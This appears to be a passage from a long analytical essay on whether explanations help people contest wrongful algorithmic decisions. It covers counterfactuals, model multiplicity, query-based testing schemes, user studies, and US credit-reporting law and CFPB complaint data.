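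The argument about rules of thumb is sound. But the proof that ranks the levels assumes that the recorded facts are correct, and Rosa's case shows what happens when they aren't. Her lender's formula gives the right answer for every set of figures, so there is no faulty decision near her recorded one and no inaccurate estimate either. Her own refusal is still wrong. The counterfactual about income also gives her much more than a sign of trouble somewhere nearby. Together with a payslip, it shows that the file is wrong and that the mistake very likely cost her the loan. (Strictly, she knows only that the lender would approve an income of $30,000. With a model as erratic as the German one, someone would have to rerun the application at $42,000 to be sure.)

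The standard of evidence in the argument is also demanding, because the evidence must be enough to overturn the decision. Huang and Grote ask only for enough to trigger a review, and a glaring contradiction with common sense could well meet that lower standard. Freiesleben and colleagues also deliberately leave out cases of discrimination, in which a counterfactual about race may itself be the evidence.

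*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) reaches a similarly pessimistic result with a different argument. It counts an explanation as informative if it narrows the range of models that the lender might be using. A counterfactual doesn't narrow the range if the model could be any smooth function, and neither SHAP nor an anchor does if the model could be any decision tree. Rosa only needs one threshold to compare with her payslip, so this result matters less for her than for someone like Yaojun, whose file is correct and who has to dispute the pattern that the model learned.

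### Evidence that could justify a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade decision-makers by their own standards: wrong feature values, conflicting predictions from equally good models, and important facts that the model did not use.

Wrong feature values are the simplest kind of error. If Rosa can prove that she earns $42,000, and the model approves her at that income, the lender should reverse its refusal. This assumes that the model is right about people with her true income, but a lender could hardly dispute that without casting doubt on the model it uses for everyone else.

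Conflicting models are harder to interpret. A lender could usually have trained many other models on the same data that predict equally well overall but disagree about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that someone whom one model refuses and an equally accurate one would approve may have grounds to question the decision. Suppose that 70 of 100 such models would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve. If the right answer is approval, 70 models are wrong. If it is refusal, 30 are. So a model picked at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about this person:

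chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share approving, share refusing)

The 30 percent bound covers all the models the lender might have ended up with, including those that would have approved the applicant, so it is not the chance that the refusal was wrong. If refusal is the right answer, the mistaken models are the 30 that would have approved, and the applicant's own decision is correct. The bound would also be 30 percent if 70 models approved and 30 refused, which would be far better evidence for the applicant. A person challenging a refusal therefore needs to know how many models approved and how many refused.

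Agreement among the models wouldn't prove much either. All 100 would use Rosa's recorded income of $24,000, so they might all refuse her even if that figure is wrong. The theorem excludes this case by assuming the data are correct.

This kind of evidence may not take much computing to produce. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small set of models can be enough if they are varied, and in one comparison such sets came close to the results from about two million models. But lenders could also remove this evidence by using the corrections proposed in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity*, which reduce disagreement between models without necessarily making them right more often about any particular person.

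The remaining kind of evidence is facts the model never considered. A student accused of using AI to cheat might produce early drafts and a version history. Yaojun could point to his blood disorder. Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of such facts with a proof that ideal predictions based on more information never lead to more normatively wrong decisions on average. As stated, the proof works only for a cutoff of 50 percent. Suppose a lender with an 80 percent cutoff has 100 applicants who each seem to have an 82 percent chance of repaying. It approves them all and can expect 18 of them not to repay. Then a new fact splits them into two equal groups, with chances of 79 and 85 percent. The lender now refuses the 50 people in the lower group, about 40 of whom would have repaid, and the expected number of errors rises from 18 to 47.

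The principle holds if we count costs instead of errors. An 80 percent cutoff makes sense if a bad loan costs four times as much as a missed good one. On that basis, the new fact reduces the expected cost in the example from 72 units to 69.5. So extra evidence helps the lender, but it doesn't guarantee fewer wrongful refusals. Applicants will also tend to submit only the facts that help them. And lenders rarely have a model that can take the new facts into account, as Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge, so a person has to weigh them.

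### Letting people question the model

If the lender let Rosa enter $42,000 and run the model again, she could check whether the mistake affected the decision. Huang and Grote propose giving people a limited number of such queries. Their proposal follows from the fact that each way a decision can go wrong calls for a different counterfactual.

There may be too many counterfactuals relevant to discrimination for a lender or employer to supply them all. A hiring model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With four yes-or-no characteristics there are 15 combinations of changes to try, and with six there are 63. The change that reveals discrimination may also not be the smallest one. Huang and Grote imagine a rejected candidate, Kenji, who would have got the job either with one more year of experience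 or if he were white. They argue that he may rely on the counterfactual about race even if the employer's program ranks the one about experience as the smaller change. But if the model has no field for race, nobody can test a change of race this way, even though a postcode may carry much of the same information.

Queries help less when a generally sound pattern doesn't fit the person. If the model has no field for Yaojun's blood disorder, no query can show what difference the disorder makes. A query can show whether a suspected input error mattered, but the person must first suspect it. Huang and Grote compare people in this position to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows their own habits best but not which of them a doctor would ask about. They therefore want case workers to help people decide what to try.

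Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, sets out a similar scheme in more detail, partly on the strength of a survey of 168 legal cases. After an adverse decision, people would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the model that decided their case. They could submit up to 50 altered applications and would get back a score, a margin of uncertainty and a percentile rank for each. The changes should be ones that ought not to matter, such as a different name or another word for the same skill. Any of these results would be grounds for an appeal:

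- The change turns a refusal into an approval, or the reverse.
- It moves the person by more than 15 percentile points.
- It moves the person by more than 5 points when they are within 10 points of the cutoff.
- At least three changes have effects that fit a known pattern of discrimination.

In Stewart's example, a hiring system gives Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. If she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, and she would win her challenge if it couldn't.

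Stewart presents the thresholds as starting points for regulators, not established values. The 15-point threshold is meant to exceed random variation, which was 2 to 5 points in informal tests. Stewart also estimates that about 40 percent of changes would exceed a 10-point threshold and about 8 percent would exceed a 20-point one. If these figures are roughly right, the thresholds are too easy to meet. Even with the 20-point threshold, someone who tried ten changes would have a 57 percent chance of at least one result above it, assuming the results are independent, and someone who used all 50 would almost certainly get one. Some of those results would reflect real bias, but reviewers would need to know how many changes the person had tried.

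The thresholds don't matter in Rosa's case. Anyone can turn a refusal into an approval by entering a higher income, and the lender is right to take a higher income into account. Rosa's query is evidence only because she has a payslip to support it.

The main objection to such schemes is that people will game them, learning which inputs lead to approval and adjusting their applications without becoming any better qualified. Stewart replies that 50 queries are too few to map a complicated model. Finding the threshold for a single input takes several queries, so testing ten inputs would use up all 50, and the person still wouldn't know how the inputs interact. Stewart also points out that civil rights groups have tested landlords with matched pairs of applicants since 1968 without the gaming that critics predicted.

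The reply holds for complicated models but fails for simple ones. Three queries reveal the formula Rosa's lender uses. An income and debt of zero give a score of 0, an income of 1 adds 5, and a debt of 1 subtracts 10. A formula of this type with *n* inputs takes *n* + 1 queries, so 50 queries would reveal one with 49 inputs. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) demonstrated the same approach on logistic models, a common type of scoring model, by solving equations built from the models' scores. The housing precedent is also weaker than it looks, because the testers don't want the flat and have no reason to game the decision.

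A lender could make reconstruction much harder by answering only "approved" or "refused". Finding an income threshold to the nearest $1,000 in a range of $100,000 would then take about seven queries, and finding thresholds for ten inputs would take about 70 queries. Rosa would be unaffected because she needs only one answer. Maria could still show that her graduation year decided the outcome, but Stewart's percentile thresholds would no longer work.

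The harm a reconstructed formula could do depends on what the lender verifies. Knowing that income counts for five points doesn't help anyone forge a payslip. The danger is greater where nobody checks the applicant's answers or where the model is used to detect fraud. In fraud cases, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests.

Organisations could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one. Slack and colleagues had already shown that a model can treat artificial cases differently from real ones. Stewart compares such cheating to rigging car emissions tests, and proposes surprise inspections with unusual queries, logs that record any difference in processing, and penalties. The remedy Huang and Grote suggest for Aisha avoids this problem for input errors, because the real application is rerun with the corrected figure and there is no separate test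 version to rig.

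## What people do when they are given an explanation

Rosa can catch the clerk's mistake because she reads the sentence about her income, knows what she earns and has a reason to care about the difference. Other people might skim the letter, or notice an error and let it go. In most research on this, people say whether they understand an explanation, whether they find the decision fair, and sometimes whether they would want to appeal. Successful challenges hardly appear in the experiments, and the few on record come from interviews.

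People expect explanations to help. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) thought explanations would let them find wrong data behind a poor credit score. One American participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal."

### Explanations and perceived fairness

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, had 267 online participants read about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had refused their loan application. About half, chosen at random, also saw how much each piece of information counted in the decision and what changes would have led to approval. The researchers also varied whether a bank employee checked cases in which the algorithm was unsure, whether the loan was for a house or a holiday, and whether Kim could contest the refusal. Kim either couldn't contest it, could object and send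 more information, or could ask a new human reviewer for a fresh decision.

Participants who saw the explanation rated the information Kim received as much fairer. The explanation accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in these ratings that the other factors did not explain. Having the chance to contest the decision improved ratings of the procedure, but the employee's checks had no detectable effect on those ratings.

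Participants did not value a right to contest more when Kim had reasons to argue with, although they might be expected to if explanations make that right more useful. The data were about 13 times as likely if the explanation made no difference to the value of the right as if it did. Even participants who read that Kim could contest the refusal tended to disagree that Kim had a voice in the process. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average was −1.84 without a right to contest, −0.81 with a right to object and −0.65 with a new reviewer.

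Before the main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people which explanations would best tell an applicant what to use in a challenge. A combination of input weights and counterfactuals was the most popular, with 29 percent of the choices, compared with 17 percent for counterfactuals alone. But these are opinions about usefulness, and nobody could use either kind of explanation to find a mistake because Kim's story doesn't indicate whether the bank was wrong.

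Other studies of perceived fairness have had mixed results. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that showing people a decision tree improved their view of an automated loan system even when it refused them. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), 325 people each saw one style of explanation or none, and the style generally didn't affect how just they thought the decisions were. Differences appeared mainly when people compared several styles, which someone with a single refusal letter can't do.

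### Explanations that make people less likely to object

It isn't clear that explanations should make a refusal feel fairer. If the refusal is wrong, an explanation that makes it easier to accept could discourage the person from making a challenge that would have succeeded.

Some researchers treat acceptance as the goal. Langer and Valera, in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, asked 138 people to imagine that five banks had refused them a home loan. Participants reacted better to letters that gave any explanation than to a letter that gave none, and best to letters that advised them to raise their income or borrow less. A review of earlier user studies in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) similarly found that people tend to see counterfactuals as easier to act on, although counterfactuals that don't fit a person's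 needs may be worse than a list of important inputs. In both papers, acting on an explanation means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision (recourse) rather than challenging the original one.

To test whether an explanation can discourage people from making a justified challenge, researchers need a decision they know is wrong. John-Mathews (2021), in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, took one from German credit data, where a model refused a woman a loan but would have approved her if she had been a man. 400 people from a representative consumer panel imagined being in her position. All saw gender listed among the model's inputs. A quarter got no further explanation. Each of the others got a points table showing that women received fewer points than men, Shapley values for the inputs, or a counterfactual stating the loan amount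 and length at which the model would have approved the loan.

| Explanation | Criticised the decision | Wanted to contest it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 58% |
| Points table | 51% | 55% |
| Shapley values | 55% | 66% |
| Counterfactual | 38% | 37% |

People who got the counterfactual explanation were less critical of a sexist decision than people who got no explanation. They were also no more critical than people who got the same counterfactual from a model that ignored gender, 39 percent of whom criticised the decision. The points table showed the discrimination, but it didn't make people keener to contest the decision.

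The statistics are weaker than the table makes them look. The fall in criticism has a p-value of 0.016, but it is one of twelve comparisons with the group that got no explanation. Twelve independent tests would produce at least one result that strong about 18 percent of the time if explanations had no effect. The fall in the wish to contest has a p-value of 0.1, so it could well be chance. (That figure is odd, since a gap of 21 points between two groups of 100 would normally be significant. The test may have used average ratings instead of percentages.)

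The counterfactual also mentioned only the amount and length of the loan, because the applicant could change those. People would presumably have been angrier if it had said, "We would have approved you if you were a man." So the experiment is better evidence about the effect of leaving gender out of an explanation than about the effect of counterfactuals in general. Rosa's lender could similarly hide its mistake by sending her the sentence about debt. John-Mathews worries that companies will test explanations on customers and keep whichever produces the fewest objections.

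For *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm*, Tomaino, Abdulhalim and colleagues (2020) worked with a shopping platform whose algorithm blocked purchases when it flagged buyers as lacking the funds. Their summary in INSEAD Knowledge, *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them*, covers 16,399 blocked purchases. For every seventh one, the platform added a sentence to its standard message saying that it blocked such purchases "to ensure the financial well-being of our customers". Everyone who got only the standard message contacted customer support. Those who got the extra sentence were 7.4 percent less likely to do so, which means roughly 170 of them did not contact support.

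This is the best evidence that an explanation can reduce real complaints, although the sentence contained nothing about the customer's own case. The researchers found no fall in completed purchases, so the customers who didn't complain may not have lost much, but this doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistaken. In a later laboratory test, participants had to answer extra questions without extra pay. Some were told that the researchers had singled them out to exploit their labour, and they were still more satisfied than participants who were given no explanation.

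### Newer experiments with planted errors

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated John-Mathews's test with people in the position of someone wrongly refused. The closest recent studies look at people who use AI advice to judge something other than their own case, and their results are mixed.

In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), people decided whether claims were true and then saw explanations, some of them inaccurate. They generally stuck to their first answer, whether the accurate or the inaccurate explanation came first. Answering before they saw the explanations may have made them more stubborn. Explanations might also have no effect simply because people don't read them closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants did not read every explanation in detail, contrary to the researchers'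 assumption.

In an experiment reported in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, people evaluating new ideas were especially likely to follow an AI's advice to reject an idea if they read its reasons in narrative form. The ideas they rejected included some that an expert panel thought should go forward. But the evaluators had no stake in the ideas, and someone who has just lost a benefit may read the reasons much more sceptically. Andor et al. (2026), in *AI, Complexity, and Explanations*, registered a trial to measure whether explanations affect people's choice to overrule an AI's decision. Overruling a decision is closer to challenging it than rating its fairness is.

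### What an imagined refusal leaves out

Random assignment makes these experiments good at comparing explanations. A company or agency could use a cheap online test to throw out wording that nobody understands.

The tests are much worse at predicting how many people would challenge a real refusal. One problem is that participants know nothing about Kim beyond what the researchers tell them. Aisha can catch the bank's mistake because she knows that she has paid off her car loan. Someone pretending to be Kim has no such knowledge, so an imagined refusal can make explanations look less useful for finding input errors than they are.

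Saying that one would contest a decision is also easy and carries no risk, while a real challenge takes time and may seem dangerous. The typical participant in the experiment about Kim finished in under eight minutes. Participants had to be highly proficient in English, and 60 percent had at least a bachelor's degree. People who have lost their income might be more determined than these volunteers because they need the money, or less able to fight because they are exhausted. We can't tell which from a survey about Kim. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) recommends testing what people do as well as asking what they think.

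### Asking for evidence instead of weights

Interviews can draw on people's own circumstances. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes for short stays. Each read an invented letter from their own city accusing them of renting illegally and warning of a penalty of up to €21,750. The researchers modelled the case on a system that Amsterdam had designed but not put into use. An information sheet listed what had raised the person's risk score, starting with "street code +3.87" and "anonymous reporter yes/no +2.5".

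All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the list of numbers they were given didn't satisfy them. One complained, "Don't give me these numbers," and asked what exactly they had done wrong. Many also wanted to see the policy behind the decision.

Their objection is a good one. Suppose the city is wrong, and the owner has never had a paying guest. The street code and floor area on the sheet are still correct. The owner could check every line without finding anything to dispute, because the sheet lists the reasons for the suspicion but no evidence of a rental. A date and a copy of the advertisement would give the owner something to answer.

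More information about the system would have helped only some participants. Those who knew little about AI mostly couldn't see how they would use it in a challenge. Those who had worked on AI fairness wanted to question the model's weights and how the developers had built it. Most participants would have dealt with their own case first, and thought it would be more realistic to challenge the system itself if others had received the same letter. Many wanted an independent third party who understood both the law and the technology.

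These participants were still reacting to an accusation they knew was fictional. Studies of people who were actually refused something are more informative about what happens next.

### Why people who know the reason may still not appeal

Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, interviewed applicants for land deeds near Chennai in India and for housing assistance around Boston, along with the officials who handled their cases and the people who helped them. Their list of participants has 44 entries. Officials made these decisions without algorithms, but an applicant would face many of the same obstacles after an automated refusal. The researchers concluded that clear information about a decision is necessary for a challenge but not sufficient. They found several barriers:

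- Some people were afraid. Residents of one Indian village described a local leader who had moved them down the list for housing because they hadn't supported him in an election. In Boston, some immigrants saw an appeal as making trouble in a country to which they were grateful.
- Others doubted that they could argue their case. Women in India said that, unlike educated people, they couldn't speak "well or courageously" to officials. In Boston, language barriers and cognitive impairments made hearings harder.
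- Letters went astray or arrived too late. Boston applicants generally had ten days to respond to the housing authority, and people in homeless shelters didn't check their post regularly. One woman had followed up on her application for about a decade when she discovered that her name was no longer on the list.
- Applicants didn't know which facts mattered legally. They might describe a disability without using the term "reasonable accommodation", the legal name for an adjustment that the authority may owe them, and the authority might not ask further.
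- Help was scarce. Most local legal organisations concentrated on people about to lose their homes, which left fewer to assist people whose applications had failed.

One of the Boston applicants, a mother from El Salvador, did win her appeal. The housing authority had refused her priority status, and a case manager helped her appeal. Afterwards she told the researchers, "I still don't understand actually why we were denied." She also said she wouldn't appeal again, because she didn't want to bother anybody.

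Her case complicates the claim that an explanation is necessary, because although somebody had to understand the refusal, it didn't have to be her. In another case, people knew the reason for a refusal, but a better explanation of the rule wouldn't have helped them because the rule itself was the obstacle. Several Indian women whose husbands had disappeared couldn't get the cards that entitle widows to benefits, because they had no death certificates. The official in charge refused them repeatedly until they went to him as a group, drew press attention and got the cards at once.

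Interviews like these can't show how common each barrier is, or how many more people would have appealed without it. The researchers also found many participants through organisations that help applicants, so people who gave up alone are probably underrepresented.

### Counsellors as readers

If a helper is often the one who needs to understand the refusal, designers may have been writing explanations for the wrong reader. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors to design an interface for understanding and contesting the results of a system that detects welfare fraud. They studied what the counsellors needed, turned this into requirements, then built and evaluated early and more finished versions.

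The counsellors prioritized both information about the procedure and interactive tools for exploring the model's predictions. They wanted short, simple explanations that took account of how upsetting the information might be for a client. The researchers found that explanations could help counsellors identify grounds for a challenge and talk to clients about their cases. A conversational format let counsellors ask questions about a particular case. These findings concern the tool's design and don't show whether counsellors who use it win more cases.

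Unlike most clients, a counsellor who handles many fraud accusations may recognise an unusual reason in an explanation, or notice the same wrong entry in different files. But a counsellor looking at Aisha's refusal would still have to ask her about the car loan. This suggests sending the client a short notice listing the recorded facts to check, and giving the counsellor the fuller explanation and the means to test it.

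That arrangement would do little for people who never reach a counsellor. The Boston housing authorities already included details of legal services with their refusal letters, but Karusala and colleagues found that this didn't necessarily lead people to use those services. Case managers instead looked for people in trouble through school staff and the housing court.

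## Credit denials in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, so credit should be a good place to find out whether explanations get mistakes corrected. But the law directs people to take their objections to a credit bureau rather than the lender. Credit bureaus collect records of people's borrowing and sell them to lenders as credit reports. The three largest are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion.

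### What the notice contains

A refused applicant usually gets one letter that covers both ECOA and FCRA. Collazo explains that under ECOA, the lender must send this letter within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the letter only offers the reasons on request, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender then has 30 days to answer. The official commentary on Regulation B, the rule that implements ECOA, advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender that had enough information to decide can't give "incomplete application" as its reason.

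If the lender relied on a credit report, FCRA requires more than the bureau's name and a notice of the rights to a free copy and to dispute errors. The letter must also give:

- the credit score it used, with the date, the range of possible scores and the key factors that lowered the score
- the bureau's contact details, with a statement that it didn't make the decision and can't explain it
- the 60-day limit for requesting the free copy.

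The letter can therefore contain two lists of reasons, one for the refusal and one for the credit score. Credit reports generally don't include income, so Aisha's debt-to-income ratio can't be one of the factors behind her score. Her letter might give the ratio as the bank's reason for refusing her and "too many recent inquiries" as a reason for her score, though only the ratio relates to the bank's mistake.

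### How lenders choose the reasons

A traditional scorecard gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. To find the main reasons for a refusal, the lender compares the applicant's points with a benchmark and lists the factors with the largest shortfalls. The commentary on Regulation B accepts two benchmarks, the average for all applicants and the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose Aisha's bank, where the pass mark is 640, uses this scorecard:

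| Factor | Aisha | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 130 | 175 | 145 |
| Time in current job | 92 | 100 | 112 |
| Payment history | 390 | 375 | 383 |
| Total | 612 | 650 | 640 |

Compared with all applicants, Aisha loses 45 points on her debts and 8 on her job, so the bank's first reason is "Excessive obligations in relation to income." Compared with people who just passed, she loses 15 points on her debts and 20 on her job, so the first reason becomes "Length of employment." Either comparison is lawful. If the bank uses the second and gives only one reason, Aisha gets no hint that she should check her debts, but listing both reasons would solve this problem.

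A machine-learning model has no table of points, because the effect of one input can depend on the others. The lender has to estimate how much each input contributed, for instance with Shapley values, then discard the inputs that helped the applicant and rank the rest. A lookup table turns the top few into standard phrases. Models can have hundreds of inputs, so the lender may first combine related ones, which can change the ranking. If three inputs about debt each lower an applicant's score by 10 points and one about employment lowers it by 20, employment ranks first unless the lender combines the debt inputs, which together lower the score by 30.

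Regulation B doesn't prescribe wording for the reasons lenders give. Collazo notes that lenders must describe the factors they actually considered, even if the government's sample forms don't include them. For example, a lender that examines cash flow in applicants' bank accounts may need to write its own reasons. Lenders don't have to explain why a factor matters, so an accurate reason can still make no sense to the applicant.

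### Where a challenge goes

Aisha's letter names the bureau that supplied her credit report, so she orders the free copy. Suppose it lists her car loan as open, with a monthly payment of $400. She sees the mistake at once. The report gives her access to the evidence, which the reason code didn't.

She disputes the entry with the bureau, which normally has 30 days to investigate, or 45 in some circumstances. The bureau asks the car lender, which supplied the entry, about it and must correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or can't verify.

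The bureau can't change the bank's decision on her mortgage, and neither ECOA nor FCRA gives her a general right to a new decision. If the bureau deletes an entry, she can have it notify lenders that received her report in the previous six months, but they don't have to act on the notice. The bank may reconsider if she asks. Otherwise she has to apply again, at the interest rate then on offer.

Disputing an error can take too long to help. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023) quotes a parent whom a landlord rejected because of someone else's criminal record. The dispute would take 30 days, but the family had to move out sooner.

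Rosa is worse off than Aisha because her lender's own clerk recorded her income wrongly. The mistake isn't in her credit report, so she has nothing to dispute with a credit bureau. Neither do applicants whose information is correct but whose credit risk the model estimates wrongly. The right to dispute covers little beyond input errors that come from a credit report.

### How many credit reports contain errors

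The best-known estimate comes from a study that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published in 2013, in which 1,001 people checked 2,968 of their credit reports for errors with a research associate's help. Eyssell, Smith and colleagues report in *Accuracy of Information Maintained by U.S. Credit Bureaus* that 263 of the participants filed disputes. The table combines their figures with those in the FTC's summary, and the last three counts are approximate.

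| Stage | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed their reports | 1,001 | 100% |
| Disputed a potentially material error | 263 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed | 205 | 20% |
| Had their credit score change | 130 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 50 | 5% |

About one in five people who filed a dispute moved to a better risk tier, which could get them a loan or a lower interest rate. They had the full record and someone to help them read it, much as Huang and Grote recommend for Aisha, but no explanation of any refusal.

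The study doesn't show how many refusals are wrong, because the participants were a sample of everyone with a credit history. A changed report also isn't proof of an error, since bureaus must delete entries they can't verify. And some people whose reports stayed the same may have been right.

In 2015 the FTC reported on 121 participants with at least one unresolved dispute. They had found what they thought was an error and filed a dispute with expert help. Thirty-seven had since accepted that the disputed information was correct, while 84 still believed that some of it was wrong. Of those 84, half (42) planned to give up, 38 planned to keep going and four were undecided.

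### How many refused applicants dispute anything

There seems to be no published figure for the share of people who dispute anything after receiving an adverse action notice. The closest figure comes from a 1992 study that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen did for the credit bureaus' trade association. *Consumer Credit* (Hillman, 2003), a statement to the Senate from Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the study. Of 15,703 people refused credit, 36 reportedly disputed an error and got the refusal reversed.

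The 36 reversals amount to 0.23 percent of the refusals. The industry offered this figure as a sign that errors were rare, but it could equally mean that few people challenged them. If 5 percent of the refusals rested on a serious error, about 785 people were wrongly refused and fewer than one in twenty of them got the decision reversed. If only 0.5 percent rested on a serious error, about 79 people were wrongly refused and nearly half of them got it reversed.

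Notices at least seem to get people to look at their reports. According to trade association figures that Hillman cites, the bureaus gave consumers about 16 million reports a year, and 84 percent of these followed an adverse action. Assuming one report per person, more than 13 million people a year took up the notice's offer of a report. The association declined to say how many disputes the bureaus received, but it did say that in 2002 the bureaus confirmed the original information in 46 percent of disputes and changed or deleted something in most of the rest.

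According to a 2012 CFPB paper cited in an industry statement, PR Newswire's *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*, between 1.3 and 3.9 percent of consumers file a dispute. A GAO survey also found that few consumers had disputed anything and that consumers had limited knowledge of the process. Neither finding is specific to people who had just been refused credit, who have much more reason to file.

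The bureaus could probably fill this gap. If they can tell which reports they sent after an adverse action, they could count how many recipients then filed a dispute. Linking the disputes to new lending decisions would be harder, because lenders hold the records of those decisions.

### Reasons as a deterrent

The duty to give reasons may also serve Congress's other aim, deterring discrimination, because loan officers who have to write down a reason need one they can defend. Lenders must also keep application records for 25 months after notifying the applicant, so an examiner can check whether they refused Black applicants for "excessive obligations" but approved white applicants with the same debts. Deterrence could prevent wrong refusals even if no applicant ever filed a challenge.

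Whether an explanation helps someone challenge a credit denial depends on the reasons being true. In July 2025 Massachusetts settled with Earnest, a student loan company that used AI models to assess applicants. The state Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that some of the company's denial notices gave the wrong reasons. Employees who denied an application chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out education-related reasons, such as the type of degree or the loan default rate at the applicant's college, even though the models used them. When the real reason wasn't on the menu, employees picked another one.

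Earnest introduced a model that generated reasons for credit denials, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, without any insight into how that model had reached its decision.

Someone refused partly because of their college could have received a letter that gave other reasons, and would have had no way to tell. The Attorney General's Office uncovered the problem through an investigation that drew on internal messages and details of the company's models. It also alleged that the college default rate, which Earnest stopped using in 2017, made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised. Earnest denies the allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million, test its models for discrimination every year and keep each application's inputs and predictions.

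If the allegations are true, the duty to give reasons didn't deter Earnest from using the default rate. One case can't show whether the duty deters lenders in general, and nobody can count the lenders that dropped a factor because they would have been embarrassed to put it in a letter. The duty did give the Attorney General a separate violation to pursue, because an inaccurate notice breaks the law whether or not the lender discriminated.

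### Complaints to the regulator

Some of the best evidence on what gets errors corrected comes from complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) about credit bureaus. These complaints are only a proxy for challenges to refusals, because they concern what is in a credit report, many come from people who haven't been refused anything, and a corrected report doesn't reverse a refusal. But they show how the same companies, under the same law, treat people who say their data are wrong.

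The CFPB forwards each complaint to the credit bureau, which has up to 60 days to respond. The credit bureau records whether it granted "relief", which usually means changing the credit report. About nine in ten complainants say they have already tried to resolve the problem with the credit bureau directly.

In 2019 the three credit bureaus reported relief in nearly 25 percent of complaints, but by 2021 the figure was under 2 percent. The CFPB found that the bureaus were closing most complaints with form letters. In some letters, the bureau said it had passed the complaint to its own dispute department, but it never reported the result. In others, the bureau refused to deal with the complaint because it suspected that the sender was a credit repair firm, a business that people pay to challenge negative entries. One ground for suspicion was wording that resembled 20 or more other complaints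 sent within 45 days. This led the bureaus to suspect people who had copied the sample letters that the CFPB and the FTC publish for consumers.

The CFPB criticised these practices in January 2022, and relief became more common again that year. TransUnion reported relief in most complaints and Experian in nearly half. Equifax reported almost none, but its letters often told people that it had changed their reports. The credit bureaus had screened out earlier complaints from nearly 24,000 of the people who now got relief.

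To test whether the screening had removed mainly worthless complaints, the CFPB looked at complaints that got past it and received an individual answer. If the screening worked, these should have been stronger than the complaints the bureaus answered after relaxing it. But the bureaus granted relief in only 14 percent of them, compared with more than 56 percent of the later complaints, even when the same employees were responding. The CFPB concluded that the screening had blocked complaints that deserved relief. It seems just as likely that employees became more willing to grant relief once the regulator was watching, but that wouldn't help the bureaus' case either.

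The CFPB also compared complaints that people had sent to all three bureaus on the same day in July 2022, with the same text and attachments. Judging by the wording of their replies, Equifax changed the report in 51 percent of cases, TransUnion in 42 percent and Experian in 28 percent. Some of the gap may reflect differences in what each bureau had on file. But when one victim of identity theft sent the same complaint listing seven fraudulent accounts, TransUnion deleted most of them, while Experian confirmed nearly all of them as accurate.

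### What happened when enforcement weakened

In February 2025 a new acting director took over the CFPB, ordered it to stop nearly all its work and froze its investigations. ProPublica (2026) analysed what then happened to relief at each credit bureau.

| Bureau | Position with the CFPB | Relief on complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax | Under a consent order since January 2025 | No similar decline |
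| Experian | Facing a lawsuit filed shortly before the change of government | Nearly 20% in 2024, under 1% in 2025 |
| TransUnion | Settlement talks ended and a separate lawsuit dropped | Began falling in summer 2025, roughly halved by October |

In a consent order, which is a binding settlement, Equifax had agreed to pay $15 million, improve its dispute process, stop relying on faulty information from creditors and accept years of oversight.

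Lenders' duty to give reasons for refusals stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain either the fall in relief or the difference between the bureaus. The duty may still matter, because fewer people would discover errors without the notices. But the outcome of their complaints seems to have depended on whether the bureau had to worry about a regulator.

The experience of Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, shows how little a better explanation could help in such a case. Her credit score fell by about 85 points because of a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. She knew what was wrong, and the loan's account manager confirmed that she wasn't responsible. She disputed the debt twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB, but all three bureaus replied that they had verified it. When she sent another dispute by certified mail, TransUnion answered with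 a postcard saying it didn't believe the letter came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

The bureaus blame the fall in relief on mass filing. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 5.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting in 2025, up from a little over 150,000 in 2019. The agency's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) attributes the growth to several factors, including credit repair firms and people who give credit advice on social media, and says AI chatbots and agents are adding to it. A tool that writes a complaint in seconds can lead many more people to file without increasing the number who have a valid complaint.

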